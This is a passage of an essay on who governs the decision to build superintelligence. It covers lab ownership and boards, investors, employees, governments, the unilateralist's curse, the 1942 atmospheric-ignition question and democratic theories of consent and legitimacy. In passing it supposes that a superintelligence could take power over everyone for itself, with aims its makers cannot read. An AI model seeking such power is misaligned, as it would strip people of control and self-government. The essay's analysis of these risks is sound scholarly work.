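Anthropic has the most elaborate arrangement. It went public on November 19, 2026, and the first trades valued it at about $2 trillion. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, its seven founders jointly hold one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so four of them can presumably outvote all the other shareholders, even though the seven together own much less than half of the company. Amodei owned about 2% before the sale, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, and the other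 six have almost exactly as many shares as he does.

A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its five trustees have no financial stake in the company, and their job is to hold it to its public mission. They don't manage the company, so if they objected to a training run, they would have to persuade the directors they had chosen or choose new ones. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading of the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Before the company went public, a supermajority of investors could abolish the trust, according to Fortune (2026).

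If fewer than three founders remain for 90 days in a row, their special share becomes worthless after another 450 days, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Much could happen in that total of nearly a year and a half if the labs' own forecasts are right.

OpenAI's foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes two further conditions that Delaware's attorney general secured when the company reorganized in October 2025. Directors may not consider shareholders' profits in decisions about safety and security, and the foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release even if the model falls within the company's own risk limits. This is about the clearest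 formal veto at any of the labs, but nearly the same people sit on both boards, and Transformer says they largely defer to Altman. The foundation has since tried to add some independence. It announced that it had given a seat on its board and safety committee to Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who has no vote on the company's board.

OpenAI's directors tried to use their power in November 2023, when they dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave, Microsoft had offered them jobs, and Altman had been reinstated. Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats.

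### Investors, suppliers and employees

In an interview covered by the Lithuanian news report *Ekspertas* (Lrytas, 2026), Stuart Russell said he believes the heads of all the main AI companies would like to disarm, but none can do it alone because investors would fire anyone who tried. He said some have said so publicly and others have told him privately. Taken literally, the claim that investors would fire them doesn't fit the companies' voting rules. Outside shareholders can't vote out Zuckerberg, probably can't vote out Musk, and don't choose most of the directors who could dismiss Amodei or any who could dismiss Altman.

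Investors do have power over funding. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and $69.8 billion of that falls due within 12 months, or about $190 million a day. During a 75-day wait between models, of the kind Amodei proposes, about $14 billion would fall due. The chips could still serve customers or run safety tests during the wait. Anthropic also had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, enough to cover the year's payments with no revenue. So it can afford to wait for months, but to wait for years it would probably need investors to keep believing in it.

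The companies that sell computing to the labs often also invest in them and compete with them. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC together bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares when it went public. Amazon and Google each own stakes worth more than $100 billion. International Business Times Australia reports that strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares, but that cloud marketplaces run by partners such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft account for about 48% of Anthropic's revenue. Any of these companies could seriously harm a lab by refusing to deal with it, and TSMC could delay nearly the whole industry because it manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips. But these companies make their money by selling computing, so they have little reason to want labs to use less of it.

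Employees might be better able to restrain the labs, because the labs can't easily replace them. In 2023, OpenAI's employees took five days to overturn the board's decision to fire the chief executive, though they were not trying to stop a project. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, and a few hundred key people who refused to work on a training run could probably delay it. So far, lab employees have signed a letter asking for the means to slow down, a much weaker step than refusing to work. Their leverage may be shrinking. Claude was already helping to write 90% of Anthropic's code in late 2025, according to CBS News, and a lab that automated the rest of its research would need the consent of far fewer people.

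### What governments can block

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order that invites developers to give federal agencies access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that earlier drafts reportedly said 90 days. A classified test of hacking ability determines which models qualify. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the order states that it authorizes no mandatory licensing. Mowshowitz's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases* quotes Representative Lori Trahan's complaint that no federal agency had clear authority to step in when something went wrong.

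By October the system looked less voluntary. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it "de facto" licensing under a framework the administration had not published, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) had already criticized the June order for relying on broad executive discretion and trying to bypass ordinary rulemaking. Officials with that much discretion can pressure a company without a statute. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defense contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued to overturn the label.

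These powers, like those elsewhere, mostly concern who may use a model once it exists. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission act against a dangerous model on the European market, and Chinese companies have to register chatbots with a regulator before offering them to the public. A lab that trained a superintelligence and kept it in-house might not trigger any of these rules. The Chinese government could no doubt stop a Chinese company anyway. An American president might try to stop an American one under some emergency power, and a court would then have to decide whether that was legal. Together, the two governments could probably halt nearly all frontier training, but neither could do it alone.

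In a paper published on the day of the June order, OpenAI called for mandatory testing before release and argued that democratic governments, not individual companies, should make decisions about AI safety. The Decoder notes that such rules would also favor large, rich companies like OpenAI. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* recounts that Amodei told CBS in September he could imagine "some kind of joint governance" by a combination of elected governments, but that this would take years.

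Anthropic has promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei's comparison of these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The government requires banks to accept those supervisors and backs them with heavy fines. An evaluator invited by a company can report a problem, but the company can ignore the report or end the invitation.

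### Three meanings of "decide"

Whether a handful of people decide depends on what "decide" means. If it means holding formal power, Harris's count of six is too low. Anthropic's seven founders and five trustees, about nine members of OpenAI's foundation board, Google's two founders, Zuckerberg and Musk already make about 25, not counting Microsoft's directors or anyone in China. Going ahead takes fewer than six people, since any one company can build without the others' agreement. Nobody on either list could stop development everywhere.

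In the most familiar sense of deciding, a person considers the options and chooses one, and the outcome follows from that choice. Zuckerberg comes closest to this, because Meta would stop training large models if he wanted it to.

An organization can also decide through its rules, sometimes in a way that most of its members would not have chosen. For example, a lab might have a three-person committee that releases a model if a majority thinks the model behaves well and a majority thinks its safeguards would keep out criminals.

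| Member | Does it behave well? | Would the safeguards hold? | Should the lab release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Both conditions pass by two votes to one, so the lab releases the model, even though two of the three members think it shouldn't. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have studied this puzzle, called the discursive dilemma. Everyone on the committee answered honestly and followed the rule. If the release goes badly, it will be hard to say which of them decided on it.

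Finally, competition can produce an outcome that nobody chose. Fishing crews who all want the fish to last may still each take a little more than they should, because other crews will catch whatever they leave. Russell describes the AI race in much the same way, and Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as doing so too. The company says that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't get AI to improve AI, and that most of what Amodei means by pacing will do no good unless the whole industry does it.

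Townhall's commentary treats this competition as a kind of democracy, in which the free market "punishes bad risks and rewards useful ones". Customers influence what the labs build by choosing which models to pay for. But a customer who buys help with a spreadsheet is not voting on the next training run, and a lab can only lose business over a disaster after it has happened.

The three meanings fit different parts of the situation. Each lab's next step is an organizational decision, usually influenced most by one person or a few. The race as a whole has emerged from many such decisions. Obsolete charges that Amodei, perhaps more than anyone else, has made the decision to build "for the rest of us". This overstates his influence, since OpenAI and Google would have carried on if he had stayed in biology. But Amodei and his co-founders chose to leave OpenAI in 2021 and start another competitor.

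The labs also still have some room to choose, despite competition. OpenAI has paused training once, and Anthropic has delayed it by six weeks. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day Anthropic went public, Amodei promised to pace its training, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident of safety, and not to bend to business or political pressure. He could not sensibly promise this if competition left him no choice. It is also a stronger promise than Mowshowitz found in the prospectus. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO* (2026) that the real test would come if serving the public became costly.

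### Whether a gradual process has a stopping point

Superintelligence may be harder to refuse if it arrives as a series of models, each somewhat better than the last, with no one model that clearly deserves the name. Suppose each new model carries a 0.5% chance of catastrophe. Someone might accept that risk for the model's benefits, and then accept it again for the next one. After 20 models the total risk would be about 9.5%, which the same person might have rejected if anyone had proposed it all at once. Refusing any one model would also seem disproportionate, because it would mean giving up a lead in the race to avoid one small step.

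To develop a model, a company has to sign contracts for chips, start a training run, let the finished model work on its successor, and release the model. Somebody approves each of these steps and could refuse. Some approvals come early. Anthropic has agreed to rent some of its computing until 2033 or 2034, for models that nobody has designed yet. It could still use those chips cautiously, but it will have to pay for them either way.

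In *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the newsletter writer itbb considers who or what could delay Anthropic's next training run: the company's own scaling policy (its rules on what safeguards a more capable model requires), its customers, the partners who finance its computing, its public shareholders, or the trust. itbb argues that all but the trust have lost the power to do so or never had it, and that the company has released itself from the scaling policy. The essay may be too quick to dismiss management, which can postpone a run without outside pressure, as the six-week delay shows.

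Good thought the step that mattered most was the one in which machines take over the design of better machines, but its timing is among the hardest to pin down. A lab lets its model write some of the code, then most of it, then run experiments, then suggest them. There may never be a single day on which people hand over the work, but they could still pick a line in advance. The voting age is a line of this kind. People don't suddenly become mature enough to vote when they turn eighteen, but election officials need a date, and this one works well enough. A line for AI would be just as arbitrary and could be just as useful, if somebody other than the company trying to cross it had the power to enforce it.

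### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every developer had a clear place to stop and wanted to do the right thing, one might well go ahead by mistake. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). They give the example of a sports team planning a surprise party for its coach. If one player decides it would be more fun to tell him, the surprise is over, whatever the others think. A larger team is more likely to include such a player. When any member of a group can take a step alone, someone is more likely to take it than the group's shared judgment warrants.

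Suppose that ten developers could each build a superintelligence that would be unsafe, and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to proceed. If their judgments are independent, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one proceeds is about 65%. With two developers, it would be 19%. For ten developers to be as safe as one, each would have to cut its error rate from 10% to about 1%.

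A developer who knows this has a reason to doubt its own optimism. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each of ten developers independently judges correctly 90% of the time in either case. If one developer thinks the machine is safe and the other nine think it isn't, the odds are about 43 million to one that the nine are right. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position give weight to what the rest of the group thinks instead of acting only on their own opinion. Rivals who keep their safety research secret can't easily do this, because they don't know each other's conclusions.

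Odds of 43 million to one are far too extreme, because the labs' judgments are not independent. Their researchers read the same papers, use similar methods and move from one company to another. If all ten developers relied on one flawed test, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the chance that anyone proceeded would be only 10%. The true chance is probably between that and the 65% for independent judgments. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a shared flaw that fools every developer, and each makes enough mistakes of its own to bring its total error rate to 10%. The chance that at least one proceeds is then about 45%. But if a shared flaw did fool them all, no developer would be left to object.

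Other departures from independence make matters worse. People who think superintelligence is too dangerous to build rarely start companies to build it, so the developers are probably more optimistic than other experts who have looked at the same evidence. Once one developer goes ahead, the others may follow even if they still think it unsafe, because waiting no longer seems to protect anyone. The developers also face the question again with each new model, so each lab has repeated chances to get it wrong.

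The calculation also covers only honest mistakes. Harris says that top lab leaders privately believe there is a 20% chance that everyone will be wiped out, and that they are willing to take that risk. He doesn't name them, so nobody can check the claim. If he is right, better judgment about the danger would not stop them.

The curse can work in the other direction too. If ten regulators each had a veto, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a safe machine, a safe machine would have only a 35% chance of approval. That might be acceptable if wrong approvals could be fatal and wrong rejections only caused delay, but much of the harm from the delay would fall on people waiting for a cure.

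### Whether the bomb would ignite the air

A small group has had to judge once before whether its work might kill everyone. In the summer of 1942, physicists planning the atomic bomb met in Berkeley, and Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and if the bomb heated it enough, nitrogen nuclei might fuse and release energy. That energy would heat the surrounding air and cause more fusion, until the fire had spread around the world.

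Hans Bethe found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations and concluded that an atomic bomb was extremely unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the reasons in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946). They found that however hot the air became, it would lose more energy by radiation than it gained from nuclear reactions, so the reactions would die out. They still wanted more work done, because the argument was complicated and its experimental basis was weak. The United States had already exploded several atomic bombs by the date of their report.

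Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, later discussed the decision with the novelist Pearl Buck. According to her 1959 article, he would have stopped if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. Bethe denied that anyone had calculated such a probability, and considered the disaster impossible. Compton's figure still indicates how much risk he thought acceptable. A 10% chance of extinction, which some experts today consider realistic for superintelligence, is more than 30,000 times higher.

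The case shows that people racing a wartime enemy can take such a danger seriously, and that one of their leaders was, by his own account, prepared to stop because of it. It is weak evidence that experts usually get these questions right, because nobody would have survived to record a failure. Weapons physicists did make a large mistake in 1954, when they underestimated how one form of lithium would react in a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo. They expected the bomb to release the energy of about six million tons of TNT, but it released the energy of 15 million.

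The wartime physicists also had an easier question. They knew roughly how nitrogen behaves, and it behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. They could calculate how much energy would be gained and lost and compare the two, but nobody has an equation for what a superintelligence would do.

Compton also had only one project to consider stopping. Physicists in Germany were working separately and had no part in his decision. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled in his memoirs that Werner Heisenberg could not assure him that a chain reaction would stay under control. If the Germans had come close to building a bomb, they would have judged the danger themselves, and Compton's limit would not have bound them.

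## Whether those affected are owed a say

Arthur Compton did not ask the public when he decided how much risk of burning the atmosphere he would accept. Most people did not know that anyone was building a bomb. AI companies announce their plans, so they could ask people first, and many critics think they should.

The critics make four arguments. The first is that everybody should take part in a decision that affects everybody. The second is that nobody may expose other people to grave danger without their consent. The third is that the labs have no authority to pursue such a machine unless somebody gives it to them. The fourth is that a larger and more varied group would make a better decision. The first three, unlike the fourth, are about legitimacy, the right to make a decision that binds others, which people can lack even when they decide well.

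People can have a say in a decision without voting on it, by speaking at a hearing, joining a protest, or relying on a law that makes officials consider their interests, as Fung and Gray point out in *The All-Affected Principle*.

### The all-affected principle

A rule in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code reads, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". Its modern descendant, the all-affected principle, is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Fung and Gray report that the political scientist Robert Dahl thought this was very likely the best general rule for deciding whom to include, but quickly saw a problem with it. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should take part in US elections because the results mattered so much to them.

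The philosopher Robert Goodin accepts that conclusion. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), he argued that the principle makes sense only if it includes everyone whom any possible decision, on any possible agenda, would probably affect. If a council votes on whether to dam a river, for example, people downstream should have a vote even if the council rejects the dam, because they would have lost water if the vote had gone the other way. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), Goodin concedes that this means including nearly everyone in the world in nearly every decision, and ideally a single global democracy. He allows that such a democracy may be politically impossible, and perhaps undesirable while people care so little about distant strangers.

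The usual alternative is to let each existing country decide for itself. Goodin objects that if democracy takes the existing group of voters as given, nobody could have called it undemocratic to deny women the vote.

He also thinks that including too many people does no harm, because people with no interest in the result will vote at random and cancel one another out. But random votes cancel out only on average. Suppose that 100 people have a stake in a decision and favor it by 60 to 40, while 10,000 others vote at random. The random votes will typically favor one side by about 80, enough to overturn a margin of 20, so the majority of those with a stake will get its way only about 58% of the time.

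This problem doesn't arise with superintelligence, because everyone has a stake in it. Most national laws only slightly affect most foreigners, but a machine that could kill everyone or cure most diseases would matter as much to a farmer in Malawi as to an engineer in San Francisco. A closer comparison is Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, which Fung and Gray open with. In it, a billionaire in Texas fires sulfur into the atmosphere to cool the planet, which gives some countries milder weather and others worse storms. Neither Texas nor the US government stops him, and people in the harmed countries can't vote in either place, so one of those countries sends soldiers.

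But people affected by a decision are not always owed a say in it. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her answer matters greatly to all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. Stilz, in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, adds the example of the 35,315 applicants Harvard University rejected in 2016. They outnumbered its students and faculty, so they could have admitted themselves if everyone had been given a vote. She concludes that people and organizations have a right to make certain choices alone, within limits set by justice.

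The examples show that the principle needs limits, but they don't help the labs much. The suitors had no right to the marriage and the applicants had no right to a place at Harvard. People do have a right not to be killed, so a company that risks killing them can't defend itself by saying that the choice is its alone.

Stilz has a better objection. She argues that counting people's interests is different from giving them a vote. Suppose factories in Peru pollute the air in Bolivia. If both countries vote together, about 30 million Peruvians can outvote 10 million Bolivians and keep the factories running. The Bolivians might do better with an international commission that had to hear them and weigh their interests fairly, even without a vote on its decisions. People who fear superintelligence might also be safer with a cautious regulator than with a world referendum. But she also notes that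 a kind monarch can consider his subjects' interests and still leave them powerless. A commission would likewise protect people only as long as its members chose to or somebody could make them.

A rival rule would give a vote on a law only to people who are subject to it. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, reconstruct this rule sympathetically but find problems with even its best version. If a United States law permitted American companies to build a superintelligence, people in Kenya would not be subject to that law, so under this rule they would have no claim to a vote. The machine could still kill them, which suggests that the rule is too narrow for this case.

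Even if everyone should have a say, it may not need to be an equal one. *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) considers giving people more weight the more a decision affects them. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö suggests measuring a person's stake by the difference between the best and worst possible outcomes for that person. Suppose the worst outcome of building is immediate death and the best adds 20 years to a normal life. A 22-year-old with 60 years left then has a stake of 80 years, and an 85-year-old with six years left has a stake of 26, so the younger person's vote would count about three times as much. But if success would give everyone another 1,400 years, as Bostrom supposes in one of his calculations, their stakes would be nearly equal. Voters would therefore have to agree on what the machine might do before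 they could weight their votes this way.

Future generations are harder to include because they can't vote yet. Goodin suggests appointing guardians for them, as courts do for people who can't look after their own interests. Tännsjö replies that the unborn could not hold these guardians to account. He also warns that if the people with the most at stake can't take part, including only some of the others may bias the decision, and that it might even be better to include nobody.

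Tännsjö avoids the problem by denying that major political decisions affect distant generations, since a different decision would lead to different people being born. He concludes that such a decision can be wrong without wronging any future person, and that voters should try to answer a moral question about the distant future correctly instead of adding up interests. The machines would also have no claim to a say under his argument, even if they could have good or bad lives. The argument doesn't apply to the more than two billion children already alive, who can't vote but would live with the result longest.

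The all-affected principle therefore supports a say for everyone now alive more clearly here than in almost any other case. But it does not show that the say should be a vote. Goodin acknowledges this in his chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), where he treats whether to settle a matter by voting as a separate question from who should vote.

### Consent to danger

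Climbers may risk their own lives on a cliff, but that doesn't entitle them to endanger people below by kicking loose rocks onto a path. A simple utilitarian calculation doesn't distinguish between risking oneself and risking others, because it includes only the size and likelihood of the harm. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, contrasts utilitarianism with theories that base morality on a contract, which consider whether everyone involved consents.

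Safety regulators often make a similar distinction. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of death as roughly the most that workers should face. For members of the public, on whom somebody else imposes the risk, the figure is 1 in 10,000. A 1% risk of dying from superintelligence in a single year would be 100 times the public limit.

Hansson, a philosopher who works on risk, proposes in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, though other considerations can override it. If nothing could override it, the right would forbid almost everything. Driving to the shops or lighting a gas stove in an apartment building slightly endangers neighbors who have not agreed to the risk. Asking everyone affected first would rarely help, because a single refusal would be enough to stop the activity. If 99.9999% of the world's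 8.2 billion people agreed to something, about 8,200 would still refuse.

People with a veto could also use it to block a ban. A cancer patient might object that a ban exposes her to harm from a disease that a superintelligence could have cured. One could reply that the ban did not cause her cancer, but it would still stop other people from building something that might save her.

In *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016), Holm examines two solutions to the paralysis problem. One is that imposing a risk violates people's rights only if the risk is above some threshold. This would permit driving and cooking, but it is hard to think of a sensible threshold that would permit a 1% chance of killing everyone. Yann LeCun, who puts the risk from superintelligence below that of an asteroid strike, could argue that it falls under the threshold too. The other solution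 is that imposing even a small risk infringes people's rights, but a good enough reason can justify the infringement.

For Hansson, there is a good enough reason to expose someone to a risk only if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly meets this test, because most people endangered by other drivers also drive, or at least depend on goods that arrive by road. Superintelligence does not meet it at present. The farmer in Malawi would run the same risk of death as a founder of Anthropic, with no assurance of any of the benefits and no comparable risk to impose in return.

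The labs could improve the bargain by guaranteeing everyone a share of the benefits. But people would still disagree about whether it was worth the danger, and the builders' willingness to take the risk would not decide that for anyone else. Obsolete's complaint that Amodei made a "nonconsensual choice to gamble with all of our lives" is sound on this point.

People who never use a chatbot would face the same danger from superintelligent machines as those who do. This weakens the argument, which some people make, that the public has already consented because more than a billion people use AI. Sam Altman seemed to recognize the problem in 2016, when he told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning to let large parts of the world elect representatives to a new governance board. His reason was that if he were an outsider, he would want to know why these people got to decide what happened to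 him. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, which quotes him, complains that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has ever asked the public whether it wants their chatbots.

The argument from consent doesn't give each person a veto, but it does require the builders to justify the danger they impose on others. A vote alone doesn't satisfy the argument, since people who lose the vote haven't consented to the danger either.

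### What authorizes the labs

A company might have good aims and follow careful procedures and still have no right to the power it uses. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) gives the example of the Oversight Board, which Facebook set up to rule on disputed posts. Its rulings often seem reasonable and its procedures impeccable. But Facebook alone decided to give it power, so Lazar thinks it has no authority to govern. In his view, the people subject to power must authorize it through democratic procedures. Otherwise, even if they like the results, they are not their ruler's equals and do not govern themselves.

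In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal (2024) apply this idea to artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do any mental task at least as well as a typical person. They ask whether building one is "the kind of aim democracies should allow", and provisionally answer no. They accept that guardrails are necessary but argue that people should first decide whether they want the machine. Even if the public did want it, Lazar and Pascal would still distinguish public input from public control, because whoever invites input also decides which questions to ask.

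The labs have mostly invited input. Anthropic and a nonprofit convened about 1,000 Americans to help revise the constitution that guides its model Claude. Obsolete calls such exercises dressed-up "market research" because the company decides whether to use the answers. It adds that participants can say how they would adjust the machine but not whether it should exist. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) credits Anthropic with taking the task of writing a constitution seriously, but argues that publishing the document does not make the company accountable to the people it governs.

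*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) explains that a lab can use the same techniques to train a model on principles chosen by experts or by the public. It also cites an argument by Schuster and Kilov that existing proposals for democratic alignment all rely on procedures that are not democratic.

One objection to giving those affected a say is that companies in a free country don't need permission to invent things. Thomas Edison didn't need voters' approval to work on the light bulb. Lazar would answer that a model already governs its users to some extent, because it interprets its makers' rules and decides what it will help with. That is a fairly weak reason to give a say to people who don't use the model. A stronger reason is that a superintelligence could give its owners, or itself, power over everyone. A light bulb could not do that, and a machine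 that only proved theorems probably could not either.

American labs can also claim a kind of authorization, since their elected government has considered slowing down and refused. But hardly anyone chose a president in 2024 because of superintelligence, and Americans are only about 4% of the people who would bear the risk. A government can less plausibly authorize a company to endanger people in other countries than its own citizens.

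Lazar allows that a grave and urgent threat might justify unaccountable power for a time. A lab could describe a rival's progress as such a threat, but it would have to explain why it never asked for authority in the years it saw the threat coming.

### Whether more people would decide better

The French mathematician Condorcet argued in 1785 that a large group could be much wiser than its members. Suppose that a question has a correct answer and that three people each have a 51% chance of finding it. All three are right about 13.3% of the time (0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51), and exactly two are right about 38.2% of the time. A majority is therefore right about 51.5% of the time, slightly more often than any one of them, and this advantage grows as more people join.

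| Number of voters | Majority correct if each is right 51% of the time | Majority correct if each is right 49% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 49% |
| 101 | 58% | 42% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 26% |
| 10,001 | 98% | 2% |

If each of 1,001 voters is right 51% of the time, an average of 510.5 are right, which is 10 more than half. The standard deviation is about 16, so the correct side still loses about a quarter of the time. If each voter is right only 49% of the time, the correct side loses about three quarters of the time, and adding more voters makes it lose more often.

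Condorcet's theorem therefore can't show that the public would decide well about superintelligence unless we already know that people are right more often than not, and we don't. In the TASTE study, even safety researchers comparing ordinary research proposals agreed with one another only about as often as they would by chance.

The voters also have to judge independently. Suppose that 1,001 people get their opinions from 11 commentators, with 91 followers each, and that each commentator is right 51% of the time. Then there are only 11 independent judgments, and the majority is right about 53% of the time instead of 74%. People who learn about AI from a few famous founders and a few famous critics may be in much the same position.

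The theorem does not favor the public over experts, either. If nine independent experts are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time. Matching that would take about 4,100 independent voters who are each right 51% of the time. That many voters are easy to find, but it may not be easy to find nine independent experts who are right 70% of the time about superintelligence. If the experts share a mistaken assumption, they have the same problem as the 11 commentators.

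The political theorist Hélène Landemore's case for large groups depends more on how people differ. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), she argues that people who think in different ways get stuck at different points, so one can often carry on where another has stopped. She discusses the film *12 Angry Men*, in which a jury slowly realizes it may be about to convict an innocent man. One juror grew up around knife fights and knows how people hold a switchblade. Another notices marks on a witness's nose and realizes that she normally wears glasses. Nobody could have known beforehand that the jury would need these people, and Landemore thinks this is a good reason to include everyone, or a random sample if there are too many people to include.

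This argument fits the decision about superintelligence fairly well. A nurse may know how hospital staff behave when a machine is usually right, and a retired arms inspector may know how governments hide things. Few AI researchers know much about either. But diversity helps only if people listen to one another and can recognize a good point. The film ends happily partly because the evidence is simple enough for twelve strangers to check.

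Rost adds that Landemore assumes the people in the group have the same basic kind of mind, and does not consider what happens when one participant's abilities differ in kind from everyone else's. This limit matters if citizens are judging a superintelligence's plans, but less if they are considering whether to build one, because all the participants are still human.

Condorcet's arithmetic also applies only to questions with a correct answer, such as whether a design will stay under control, so it can't help a group decide how much risk is worth taking.

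### The case against a public decision

The most common objection is that the public doesn't know enough. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart reply in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) that people often mistake questions about what is worth building for technical ones. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines artificial general intelligence by its ability to outperform people at "most economically valuable work". Computer science does not show that paid work matters more than, say, caring for a parent, so the definition involves a judgment about what is valuable.

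The objection still has some force, because people's votes depend on their beliefs about the facts as well as their values. Two people who care about the same things may vote differently if one thinks the risk of extinction is one in a million and the other thinks it is 10%. Voters would need time with people who know the subject. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a panel of residents, none of them researchers in the field, to decide whether local universities could safely splice genes. After months of hearings, the panel recommended allowing the work with stricter safeguards than the federal government required. But the panel was judging experiments that biologists could already describe, which was easier than judging a machine nobody has built.

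Another objection is that society has never put inventions to a vote, and would have made little progress if it had. Townhall argues that voters would block most advances because fear tends to outweigh everything else. Nobody voted on the printing press or the internet, but in 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against starting up a finished nuclear power plant, and it never opened. Voters don't always choose caution, though. In 1998 the Swiss rejected a proposed ban on several kinds of genetic engineering by about two to one.

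Most inventions also don't need a vote, because people can try them, limit the damage and change their minds. This is a good reason to let inventors and customers decide about ordinary products, including most AI products, but it is much weaker for a machine whose effects may be irreversible.

Some opponents of a public decision think markets already give those affected a say. Friedrich Hayek, an economist who championed free markets, thought they could process more information than human planners. A price reflects what millions of people want and know, including things they could not explain to an official. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, objects that companies partly shape the wants they then satisfy, and that AI is making them better at it.

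A bigger problem is that prices leave out harm to people who don't buy the product. US regulators value preventing one death at about $13 million when they assess safety rules. At that rate, a company that had to pay for a 1% risk of killing everyone would owe more than $1,000 trillion, roughly nine times what the world produces in a year. No lab has to pay this, so a lab's success in the market doesn't show that the risk is worth taking. Markets also give people with more money more influence, and they give no influence to children, who would live longest with the result.

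Townhall's better argument separates legitimacy from competence. A vote can let people consent to power without making their decisions wiser. Townhall concludes that people should decide democratically "who holds power and how far that power reaches", but not what the future looks like. But if a superintelligence would hold great power, or give it to its owners, then deciding whether to build one is partly deciding who holds power, and by Townhall's own test the public should have a say.

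A majority vote can impose serious losses on the minority. If 60% of the world voted to build, nearly 3.3 billion people would face a danger they had voted against. If 60% voted to wait, some people with fatal diseases would lose their best chance of a cure because healthier voters were in less of a hurry. This is the strongest objection to a simple vote, but it doesn't justify leaving the decision to the labs, which can impose the same losses with far fewer people agreeing.

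Requiring a larger majority might protect the losers better. Goodin notes that such requirements seem suitable for big decisions, like changing a constitution. Much would then depend on what happens if neither side gets enough votes. A third of the voters could prevent building if it needed a two-thirds majority, or keep the labs going if stopping needed one. At present, building continues by default, and no vote approved that default.

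The last objection is that public deliberation is too slow. Obsolete quotes a February interview in which Amodei suggested that representative governments might one day have input into Claude's constitution, but said he would not do this now because legislatures take so long. If labs release a new model every few months, a law that takes three years may be out of date before it takes effect. This is a good argument against having a legislature settle technical details, but a weaker one against asking the public whether to build a superintelligence at all, since that question doesn't change with each model. The labs also set much of the pace themselves, so they can't fairly use it to argue that nobody else has time to take part. Competition is a better excuse, but only while their rivals refuse to slow down too.

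### Consent to what nobody understands

All of this assumes that people could understand what they were agreeing to. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), which considers whether AI could replace voting, argues that political legitimacy is rooted in informed consent and that "one cannot commit to something one does not understand". If people could not understand a superintelligence, perhaps nobody could validly agree to build it.

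Medical practice suggests that it is too strict to require people to understand a technology before they can consent to it. Patients agree to general anesthesia although scientists still dispute exactly how it causes unconsciousness. Volunteers in the first human trial of a drug agree to take it before anyone knows how it will affect people, which the trial is meant to find out. They need to understand what the researchers plan to do, what might go wrong, how much is unknown, and what will happen if they refuse, but they can understand all of that without understanding the drug.

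By the same reasoning, people could give informed consent to a gamble on a superintelligence without understanding the machine. They would need to know three things, which most adults could understand: that its makers could not read its reasoning or be sure of its aims, that the result might be anything from long life to extinction, and that experts disagreed widely about the odds.

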